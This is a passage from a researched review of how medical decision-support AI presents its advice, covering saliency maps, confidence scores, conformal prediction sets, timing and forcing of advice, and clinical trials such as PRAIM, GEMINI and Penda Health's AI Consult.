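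By these figures, physicians spoiled 7.2% of the AI's right answers with boxes and 14.7% with typical examples, and both groups corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the cases, physicians would score 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical examples, while the AI alone scored 75%. Boxes did better because they led physicians to follow an AI that was usually right, not because they helped them catch its mistakes. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than the advice alone.

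One study compared how accurately 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans with and without AI explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The difference between the last two was not significant, and because the neurosurgeons always saw the map last, even a real gain might have come from looking at the scan again. None of the 14 studies covered by another review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, tested how explanations affected readers or their workflow.

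### Highlighted words and written reasons

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that explanations had helped in earlier studies only when the AI was more accurate than both people working alone and people working with it. In one study, people identified fake reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's advice and explanations, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even if it didn't help them judge its advice.

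Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. In their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the test questions. In every condition, people with AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly increase the gain. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

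A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how this happened. Highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer made people more likely to follow wrong advice. The effect was weaker when the display also highlighted words for the opposite answer. If a review began with praise and ended in disappointment, and only the praise was highlighted, a reader could easily stop there and miss the ending. The team then tried a design that explained both answers only when the AI was unsure, but it did not significantly improve accuracy either.

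The format of a language model's explanation can affect diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with explanations in several formats. A trade-press summary, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, although familiar to doctors, increased the risk of following a wrong suggestion. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because it contains separate claims that a radiologist can compare with the image, such as the position and shape of a shadow. However, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that language models can present false medical content as fluently as true content.

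### When is checking cheaper than starting again?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that an explanation helps only if it makes checking the AI's answer easier than working out the answer unaided. Vasconcelos and colleagues make a similar argument about the effort and benefits of checking. Marking a route through a maze is a useful explanation because it is usually easier to confirm a route than to find one. A heat map over a shadow on the lung saves a radiologist the search, but she still has to decide whether the shadow is pneumonia, which may be the hard part. If checking takes as much work as a fresh diagnosis, she may accept the AI's advice without checking it. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify.

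The argument fits the beer reviews well. Highlighted words can't show that the rest of the review contains nothing important, so a careful reader still has to read all of it. The argument also fits Sossavi and colleagues' finding that second readers removed more of the AI's false alarms when the marked spot was easy to recognise as harmless. An explanation may also let people check only part of an answer. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a small study of cancer staging, radiologists said in interviews that one display helped them verify individual lesions but not the logic used to derive a stage from them.

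The experiment with boxes is harder to interpret because physicians who agreed quickly may have skipped checking, or the boxes may have helped them confirm a real finding quickly. The second possibility would explain why the boxes helped when the advice was right, but they did not help physicians as much in rejecting wrong advice.

Jabbour's trial is the hardest case for the argument. It takes a second to see that a heat map is on the bones instead of the lungs, yet the maps barely helped. Quick checking may therefore be necessary, but it isn't sufficient. The explanation also has to look different when the AI is wrong, and the reader has to know what difference to look for. The maps in Jabbour's trial could show such a difference, but clinicians apparently did not recognise it or act on it. In Chapagai's data, the explanations looked nearly the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

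Even a fairly informative map would not be enough reason on its own to overrule the AI. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its map looks odd in 30% of the wrong cases and 10% of the right ones. The radiologist would see 12 odd maps. If she rejected the AI's answer each time, she would overturn 9 right answers to correct 3 wrong ones. If she instead reread those 12 X-rays from the beginning, she would have a chance to catch 3 of the 10 errors. She would still miss the other 7 if she trusted the AI whenever the map looked normal.

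One response is to show the evidence without a verdict, as some fact-checking tools do, so that people have no answer to accept without reading the evidence.

### Auditing and learning

The case for heat maps is stronger when they are used to audit a model before or during its use. An auditor can look for patterns across many cases, without deciding from a single map whether one patient's diagnosis is right. Wienholt and colleagues describe a network that wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Maps from all four methods they tried highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to treat the condition, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The paper also cites earlier networks that relied on "L" and "R" markers to detect pneumonia, or on markers and image borders to detect COVID-19. A developer who discovers such a shortcut can change the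 training data, which helps later patients.

Heat-map audits can miss a bias that affects the whole image, such as one caused by scanner software that changes the contrast, because there is no particular location for the map to highlight. Changes in the maps are also hard to interpret. At Stanford, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest than at the training hospital for five of six findings. Such a shift could alert a hospital that its images differ from the training data, but Chapagai and colleagues found that it did not show whether decisions had become less reliable. They recommend using a hospital's labelled cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores before using any for explanation-based checks.

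Explanations might also teach people to judge better themselves. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed this as the main use of explanations once an AI is much better than people, as in chess or Go. The medical imaging review describes one promising method, the counterfactual explanation, which shows how an image would have to change for the AI to reach a different conclusion. In a randomised study of 118 people, counterfactuals scored higher than two kinds of saliency map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and a questionnaire cannot show whether seeing these explanations would help radiologists read later X-rays without them.

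## Should the aid show confidence scores or several possible answers?

A confidence score or a list of possible answers can show people how sure an AI is, but not always which of its answers are wrong. In Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray data, confidence separated correct flags from false alarms better than heat maps did, though not well. An aid can display confidence as a percentage, as a coloured signal with a few levels, or indirectly, by listing more answers when the AI is less sure.

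### Why a calibrated probability can mislead

The raw scores of neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so developers adjust them using cases with known answers. But even a perfectly calibrated score can be uninformative. An AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases and shows "80%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet the percentage doesn't help a doctor find the 20 errors. Another AI might also be right in 80 of 100 cases but show 98% beside 50 answers and 62% beside the other 50. It is equally accurate and well calibrated, but 19 of its 20 errors are among the answers marked 62%, so a doctor knows which answers to check most carefully.

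A calibrated probability also reflects only the information the AI has. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a doctor who knows more about the patient than the AI does can make a worse decision by trusting its probability over her own information.

A doctor can go wrong even if she tries to combine her own confidence with the AI's. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that if a rational doctor treats a patient at given levels of confidence that the patient is ill, she would also treat if she or the AI were more confident. They prove that with some perfectly calibrated AIs, no policy of this kind gives the best decisions. In the following example, the doctor should treat anyone who is more likely to be ill than healthy.

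| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts illness | 10 of 100 ill | 80 of 100 ill | 90 of 200 ill |
| Doctor suspects illness | 70 of 100 ill | 40 of 100 ill | 110 of 200 ill |
| Total | 80 of 200 ill | 120 of 200 ill | 200 of 400 ill |

The AI is calibrated, and the patients the doctor suspects are ill more often than those she doubts. But among the patients she suspects, illness is more common when the AI gives the *lower* figure. This could happen if a harmless scar tends to raise both her suspicion and the AI's figure, while her suspicion tends to come from her examination when the AI's figure is low. The best policy is to treat when either the doctor suspects illness or the AI gives the higher figure, but not both, which is the right decision for 300 of the 400 patients. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as her own confidence or the AI's rises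 can get at most 280 right, by treating everyone except the patients she doubts who also get the lower figure.

### Calibrating to the user's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose human-aligned calibration. An AI is aligned with a doctor if patients are never less likely to be ill when her confidence that they are ill, or the AI's, is higher and the other is no lower. Developers can achieve this by calibrating the AI separately within each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, the system would first ask for her opinion. If she suspected illness, it would show 70% instead of 40%, and 40% instead of 60%. If she doubted it, it would show 10% instead of 40%, and 80% instead of 60%. She could then treat everyone above 50% and get 300 right. The hospital would need past cases that recorded her confidence, the AI's score and whether the patient was ill.

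In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), the same researchers tested the idea on 703 people playing an online card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a randomly drawn card and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could revise their guess. Three groups had equally well-calibrated AIs but saw different samples of cards. In the least aligned group, the game skewed the sample towards the AI's figure, so the player and the AI tended to be wrong in the same direction. When players started with the worse guess, they corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned one.

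The skewed samples also changed what players knew about the pile, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner test, a fourth group saw samples skewed in the same way as the least aligned group's, but used an AI recalibrated using other players' confidence. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but players ended with the better guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The researchers expect a larger benefit from finer recalibration with more data.

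### How conformal prediction builds a list

Conformal prediction turns an AI's scores into a list of possible answers, called a prediction set. The list is longer when the AI's prediction is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s.

Suppose a clinic wants lists that contain the correct one of four skin diagnoses 90% of the time. It takes 99 past cases that the AI did not train on. For each one, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means that the AI thought the truth unlikely. The clinic sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes as its threshold the one in position

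(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

where α is the accepted error rate and n is the number of past cases. Here the position is 0.9 × 100, or 90th. If the 90th score is 0.85, the aid will show every diagnosis to which the AI gives a probability of at least 15%.

| Diagnosis | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 90% | 45% |
| Melanoma | 6% | 30% |
| Benign keratosis | 3% | 17% |
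| Basal cell carcinoma | 1% | 8% |
| List shown | Mole | Mole, melanoma, keratosis |

The coverage guarantee is

P(the list contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, if she comes from the same population as the past patients. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the true diagnosis is on the list. The AI's percentages don't have to be calibrated. A poor AI can still reach 90% coverage, but it needs longer lists. The guarantee can fail if the clinic's patients or cameras change.

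### Ninety per cent on average

The guarantee holds on average across all patients, so coverage can be lower for some groups. If the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 846 of 900 patients with light skin (94%) and 54 of 100 with dark skin (54%), overall coverage is still 90%. A clinic can aim for 90% within each group it names in advance, but it needs more past cases. Rare diagnoses have the same problem. In simulations, *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) improved decisions on the worst-served categories but made decisions on the best-served ones slightly worse.

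The 90% is also not the probability that a particular list is right. For example, a list of all four diagnoses would be certain to contain the correct one. Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers sometimes describe the guarantee as if it applied to the individual patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) makes a similar mistake when it says that a 95% list of diseases B and D means the patient has a 95% probability of having one of them.

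The guaranteed coverage is also an average over all the samples of past cases a clinic might have drawn, so a single clinic's coverage can be lower. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for any sample size, inexperienced clinicians may rely on samples that are too small. About 13% of clinics would have true coverage below 80% if each used only 9 past cases, compared with fewer than 1% if each used 99.

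Even a list with good coverage doesn't show how likely each diagnosis is. The second patient would get the same list if the AI gave melanoma 60% and a mole 22%. The missing probabilities matter less to a doctor who wants to avoid the worst outcome, since she might order a biopsy either way. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) works out the best decisions for someone who relies only on the coverage guarantee and guards against the worst case. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

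A list of possible answers can include the right one when the AI's first choice is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the list contained the correct label in 79.7% of the AI's errors. But longer lists would raise that figure without making the choice any easier, and the study did not test human readers.

### Lists that advise and lists that bind

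Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial of lists of possible answers that people were free to ignore. Each of 450 online participants recognised objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. Some had no help, some saw the AI's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal list, which varied in length. The two kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often.

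People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed ones on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones, but the AI's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. The AI alone also did better than assisted people at classifying names. Assisted people did better than the AI only at recognising objects, where people were already more accurate than the AI without help. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their meta-analysis.

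Conformal lists helped most when they contained a single answer, which is in effect the AI's first choice marked as high confidence. No group saw one answer with a percentage, so the trial can't show whether a list is better than an ordinary confidence score.

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) requiring people to choose from the aid's list of possible answers, so that good results would not depend on their knowing when to ignore it. The designer then has to balance the difficulty of choosing from a longer list against the greater risk that a shorter one excludes the correct answer, which makes an error certain.

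After earlier simulations, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested the idea with 2,751 online participants. They made 194,407 judgments about distorted photographs from the collection that Steyvers and colleagues had used. Some had to choose from the list, while others could also pick "Other" and name a different category. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the AI 84.8%. At every competitive coverage level, people who had to choose from the list did better than those who could name another category.

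Letting people choose an answer outside the AI's list helps only if they find more correct answers missing from the list than they lose by rejecting correct answers on it. These participants had no information about the photographs beyond what the AI had. A doctor who has examined the patient might make better use of the option to go outside the list, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with medical experts.

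Binding lists can also cause errors that people would not have made alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) offers a way to cap how often this happens, but reports a trade-off between reducing this harm and raising average accuracy. In a hospital, a binding list would also be hard to call a "decision aid", because the doctor could not record a diagnosis that the software had excluded.

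A conformal list may not be the best list for a particular person, even at the best coverage level. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The person never confuses the second with the third, but often picks the first by mistake. She is right 49% of the time with all three on the list, and 60% of the time with only the second and third. Standard conformal prediction would never produce that shorter list, because it adds answers from most to least likely.

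Finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, so De Toni and colleagues build one by repeatedly adding the answer that most improves the person's expected accuracy. They tested this on a simulated person who made the same kinds of mistakes as real people. On the most distorted photographs, the simulated person scored 60.3% alone, 86.0% with the best conformal lists and 87.4% with lists built by the new method, while the AI alone scored 79.2%. The method used exact information about the simulated person's habits, which would not be available for a real person. A doctor might also reasonably object to a list that leaves out the most likely disease because she tends to overdiagnose it.

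### Seven probabilities, one score or similar images

An aid can combine the two approaches by showing several answers with a probability for each. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared this with other displays. The 302 participants, more than half of them qualified dermatologists, sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with the AI's help. The AI showed a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or similar past images with known diagnoses.

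Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% with the seven probabilities but did not improve with the other two displays. A second look at the image can't explain the gain, because participants got one with every display. But the task favoured the seven probabilities. Three of the diagnoses were malignant, so even a correct malignancy score could not identify which of them was right, though it might be enough for deciding on a biopsy. Similar images took 16.5 seconds per case, compared with 4.6 for the probabilities, and participants increasingly ignored the images.

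Participants who disagreed with the AI's first choice usually kept their own diagnosis only if the AI ranked it second or third. Experts who were confident in their first diagnosis gained nothing from the AI. Seeing the alternatives did not protect people from a confident error by the AI. When the researchers altered the probabilities to put a wrong diagnosis first, a median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a median loss of 6.3.

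In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated the seven-diagnosis task with a stronger AI, PanDerm. Accuracy among 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80% when they saw PanDerm's probabilities. PanDerm alone scored 81%. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 points and the most skilled gained 6.

In a second experiment, 37 dermatologists, general practitioners and other health workers diagnosed photographs covering 128 skin conditions. Their average score on a four-point scale rose from 2.83 to 3.08 with PanDerm's help, but PanDerm alone scored 3.6. The help closed about a third of the gap between them and PanDerm, compared with more than nine-tenths in the seven-diagnosis task. Yan and colleagues see the remaining gap as a sign that clinicians used the advice selectively and kept their autonomy. For accuracy, though, the clinicians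 relied on the advice too little, perhaps because the right answer is harder to recognise among 128 conditions than among seven.

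## When should the person see the AI's opinion?

If a doctor sees an AI's probability or list of diagnoses early, it can steer where she looks and what she expects to find, but if she sees it late, it has to change an opinion she has already formed. Psychologists call the pull of an early opinion on a later judgment anchoring, and that early opinion can be the AI's or the doctor's own.

Designers can show a doctor the AI's opinion before she studies the case, while she studies it, or after she records her own answer. They can also have her answer first and show the AI's opinion only if it conflicts with hers.

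| Order | Attention | Likely anchor | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Starts with what the AI has named | AI's answer | Low if she accepts the answer |
| AI alongside | Moves between the case and the AI's output | AI's answer | Checking the output while reading |
| Person first, then AI | Unaided search of the whole case | Her own answer | Reopening every case |
| AI only on disagreement | Unaided search, then the disputed point | Her own answer | Reopening a few cases |

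Experiments support the column on anchoring better than the one on effort.

### Giving a provisional answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them. The AI flagged any finding with a confidence of at least 60%.

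The radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of flagged findings, compared with 65% in the person-first group. The difference came mostly from less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the two groups' rates were nearly equal (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully whatever the AI suggested.

The person-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, although they had disagreed with the AI on well over a thousand. This hurt their accuracy, because the AI was more accurate than they were. Yet final accuracy was 91% with the AI alongside and 90% with the person first. These totals are not very informative, since only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. Findings on which experts usually agree give a more useful comparison. When the AI was right about these,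 accuracy was 96% with the AI alongside and 94% with the person first. When it was wrong, accuracy was 62% with the AI alongside and 66% with the person first. With so few radiologists, these gaps could be due to chance, but they are what anchoring would produce.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer took no longer than those who had it alongside, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But those who answered first felt that the AI slowed them down, and called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Seeing the AI's answer early may also have made disagreement with it more informative. When radiologists identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those with the AI alongside wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, while those who had answered first wanted one 9% of the time.

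### Adding friction on purpose

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgment to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis have the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One design made people answer before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it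 only if they clicked a button. The table gives the share of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The designs did not differ significantly from one another. Across all meals, they made almost no difference to accuracy, because people also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions.

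This trade-off depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose that a delay raises people's accuracy by g points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by l points when the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability a, the delay improves accuracy overall only if

a < g/(g + l).

In the meal experiment, g was 19 and l about 5, so forcing would help if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. It was right 75% of the time, close to that break-even point. For the dog X-rays, g was roughly 4 and l roughly 2, so the break-even point was about 67%, far below the AI's 94% accuracy. Friction that only makes people more resistant to advice therefore suits a weak AI better than a strong one.

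Friction also makes people like a design less. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement 11% of the time, up from 2%. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

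### Physicians and a second opinion that was not independent

Physicians were more willing than the veterinary radiologists to revise a first answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 43 physicians answered before reading the AI's comparison of its assessment with theirs. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Having to confirm or change their answers after reading the comparison may have made the AI harder to ignore than a flag on an X-ray.

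Seeing the AI first still had some advantages. The 27 physicians in that group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. They also spent less time per case (631 seconds versus 688), but that difference could be due to chance.

A flaw in the person-first design may have contributed to its lower score. Physicians pasted their answers into the system together with the case, and the AI often failed to analyse the case independently first, as instructed. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a check of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of person-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A repeated diagnosis looks like confirmation but adds no evidence. Developers could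 avoid this by generating the AI's analysis before giving it the physician's answers, so the trial may understate the value of an independent second opinion.

When advice appears throughout a consultation, it is harder to tell whether a doctor followed it or reached the same conclusion independently. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore recorded the copilot's suggestions even in consultations where doctors could not see them. When the leading suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they saw it and 19 of 47 (40%) where they did not. Much of what looked like deference was therefore doctors making the same mistake on their own, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

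### A safety net in German breast screening

PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, combined two of the orders in routine practice. Its analysis covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and if either found it suspicious, the case went to a consensus conference. For each examination, each radiologist could choose between the usual software and an AI-supported viewer from Vara, a company that employs some of the paper's authors.

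The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read, so radiologists saw the AI's opinion on these first. They read the others without any marks. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the viewer displayed an alert, marked the region and prompted her to reconsider. The researchers call this the safety net.

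Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the support and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The safety net helps explain the extra cancers. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough to trigger it. Radiologists had already flagged many of these, so the viewer showed only 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher share than the most optimistic estimate for the older detection software. The alerts were also rare, at fewer than one per 100 women.

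The paper states that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be too strong, since two readers assessed every examination and the other reader could have flagged some of the cancers independently. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer. Finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

The effect of the "normal" tags is less certain. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. The researchers could not time readings in the control group, and easy cases take less time anyway, so these figures do not show how much time the tags saved.

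Faster reading could also cause radiologists to miss cancers that the AI wrongly tagged as normal, just as readers in the eye-tracking study found fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI classified as normal. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the tags may have caused radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. This comparison is unadjusted, and chance or differences between the groups could explain the gap. Even if the tags did cause all 16 misses, that number is small compared with the 204 cancers found after alerts.

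PRAIM's estimate of the overall benefit is less reliable than its counts of alerts, because the study did not assign examinations at random. Radiologists could see the AI's tags before choosing their software. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left the AI group with too many easy cases. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 6.0 without it, but they also recalled more women (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4).

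To deal with this, the researchers changed their analysis plan and reweighted the data so that the groups matched on which radiologists had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. This raised the gain in detection from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000 and reversed the difference in recalls. Simulations supported the method, and the detection result held up under several alternatives. Still, the claim that more cancers were detected without more recalls depends on the reweighting.

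More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers, the figures were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Finding early lesions can prevent invasive disease, but it can also lead to unnecessary treatment because some would never have become dangerous. A fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence that women benefited.

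### Hiding the AI until people have finished

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in north-east Scotland in which readers completed the usual double reading and arbitration without seeing the AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her case with the AI's marks. This design kept the AI from influencing the original decision and let the researchers count exactly what it added.

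| | PRAIM safety net | GEMINI extra review |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 10,889 |
| AI alerts that people reviewed | 2,233 (0.9%) | 1,345 (12.4%) |
| Recalls after review | 541 | 55 |
| Cancers found after review | 204 | 11 |
| Reviews per cancer found | 11 | 122 |

The comparison is rough, because GEMINI cases reached the extra review only after the whole human process had cleared them, which probably left harder cancers to find. Human arbiters had already considered and cleared four of the 11 women. In a simulation with a stricter alert threshold, the senior readers would have reviewed 896 cases instead of 1,345 and found 10 of the 11 cancers.

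Most reviews were quick, with 63% taking 30 seconds or less. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, the senior readers saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, which this AI could not use. A lack of change is often a good reason to overrule the AI, but arbiters in the London study had also dismissed correct alarms for women with earlier images. GEMINI does not yet have enough follow-up to show how many dismissals were mistakes.

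Because the extra review covered only women whom human readers had already cleared, it could only add recalls. It increased recalls by 11.3% and the number of readings by 6%. De Vries and colleagues calculated that if the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both cleared a woman, recalls would return to about their usual level and readings would fall by up to 31%. GEMINI only simulated this replacement, whereas MASAI changed the number of readers for real patients. Readers might search differently if they knew that software had replaced their colleague.

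### Interrupting a consultation

A mammogram reading has a clear end, after which software can compare answers, but a consultation is a series of smaller decisions, and advice can come too early or too late for any of them. A Kenyan clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that an AI tool had helped her catch a heart problem in a child who "would have just gone home."

Penda Health tested a tool called AI Consult in its Kenyan clinics. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, clinicians originally had to press a button to get its advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt it to check the notes in the background each time a clinician finished a section, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician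 to acknowledge a serious concern before continuing, though the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

Penda had to experiment with the timing of its checks. Checks that ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy came too late, because clinicians had often explained the plan by then and found it awkward to take back. Slow responses caused similar trouble, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. They added the green tick because clinicians had been pausing to see whether a warning would appear.

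The other danger was alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because too many are unhelpful. Early versions produced red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not realistically fill, and a fault meant that acknowledging one alert could trigger another. Red alerts were still common after Penda raised the threshold. At the start of the study, 45% of visits had an initial red alert, or about nine visits for a clinician with 20 patients. The share fell to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some of the problems.

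In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved than colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda responded by coaching clinicians, recruiting enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showing clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share of red alerts left unresolved then fell substantially. The study's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors therefore reflect this management campaign as well as the software. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

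A later randomised trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, added no such incentives. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians and counted treatment failures over 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI, but the results were compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Thirteen fewer would be a large reduction when only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a failure, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the checks added little time.

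The clinicians in this trial often disregarded good warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

The experts also rated the AI group's written diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, but this may not mean that patients would receive better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem at two Nigerian clinics. Community health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician examined the same patient separately and later assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

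The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who reviewed only the written records preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Penda's error rates also came from doctors reading notes, so those rates may overstate the benefit to patients.

The model gave nearly four recommendations per patient. They were about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Although they had drafted their own plans first, they were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their choices closer to the physician's.

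## Should some cases go to the AI and others to people?

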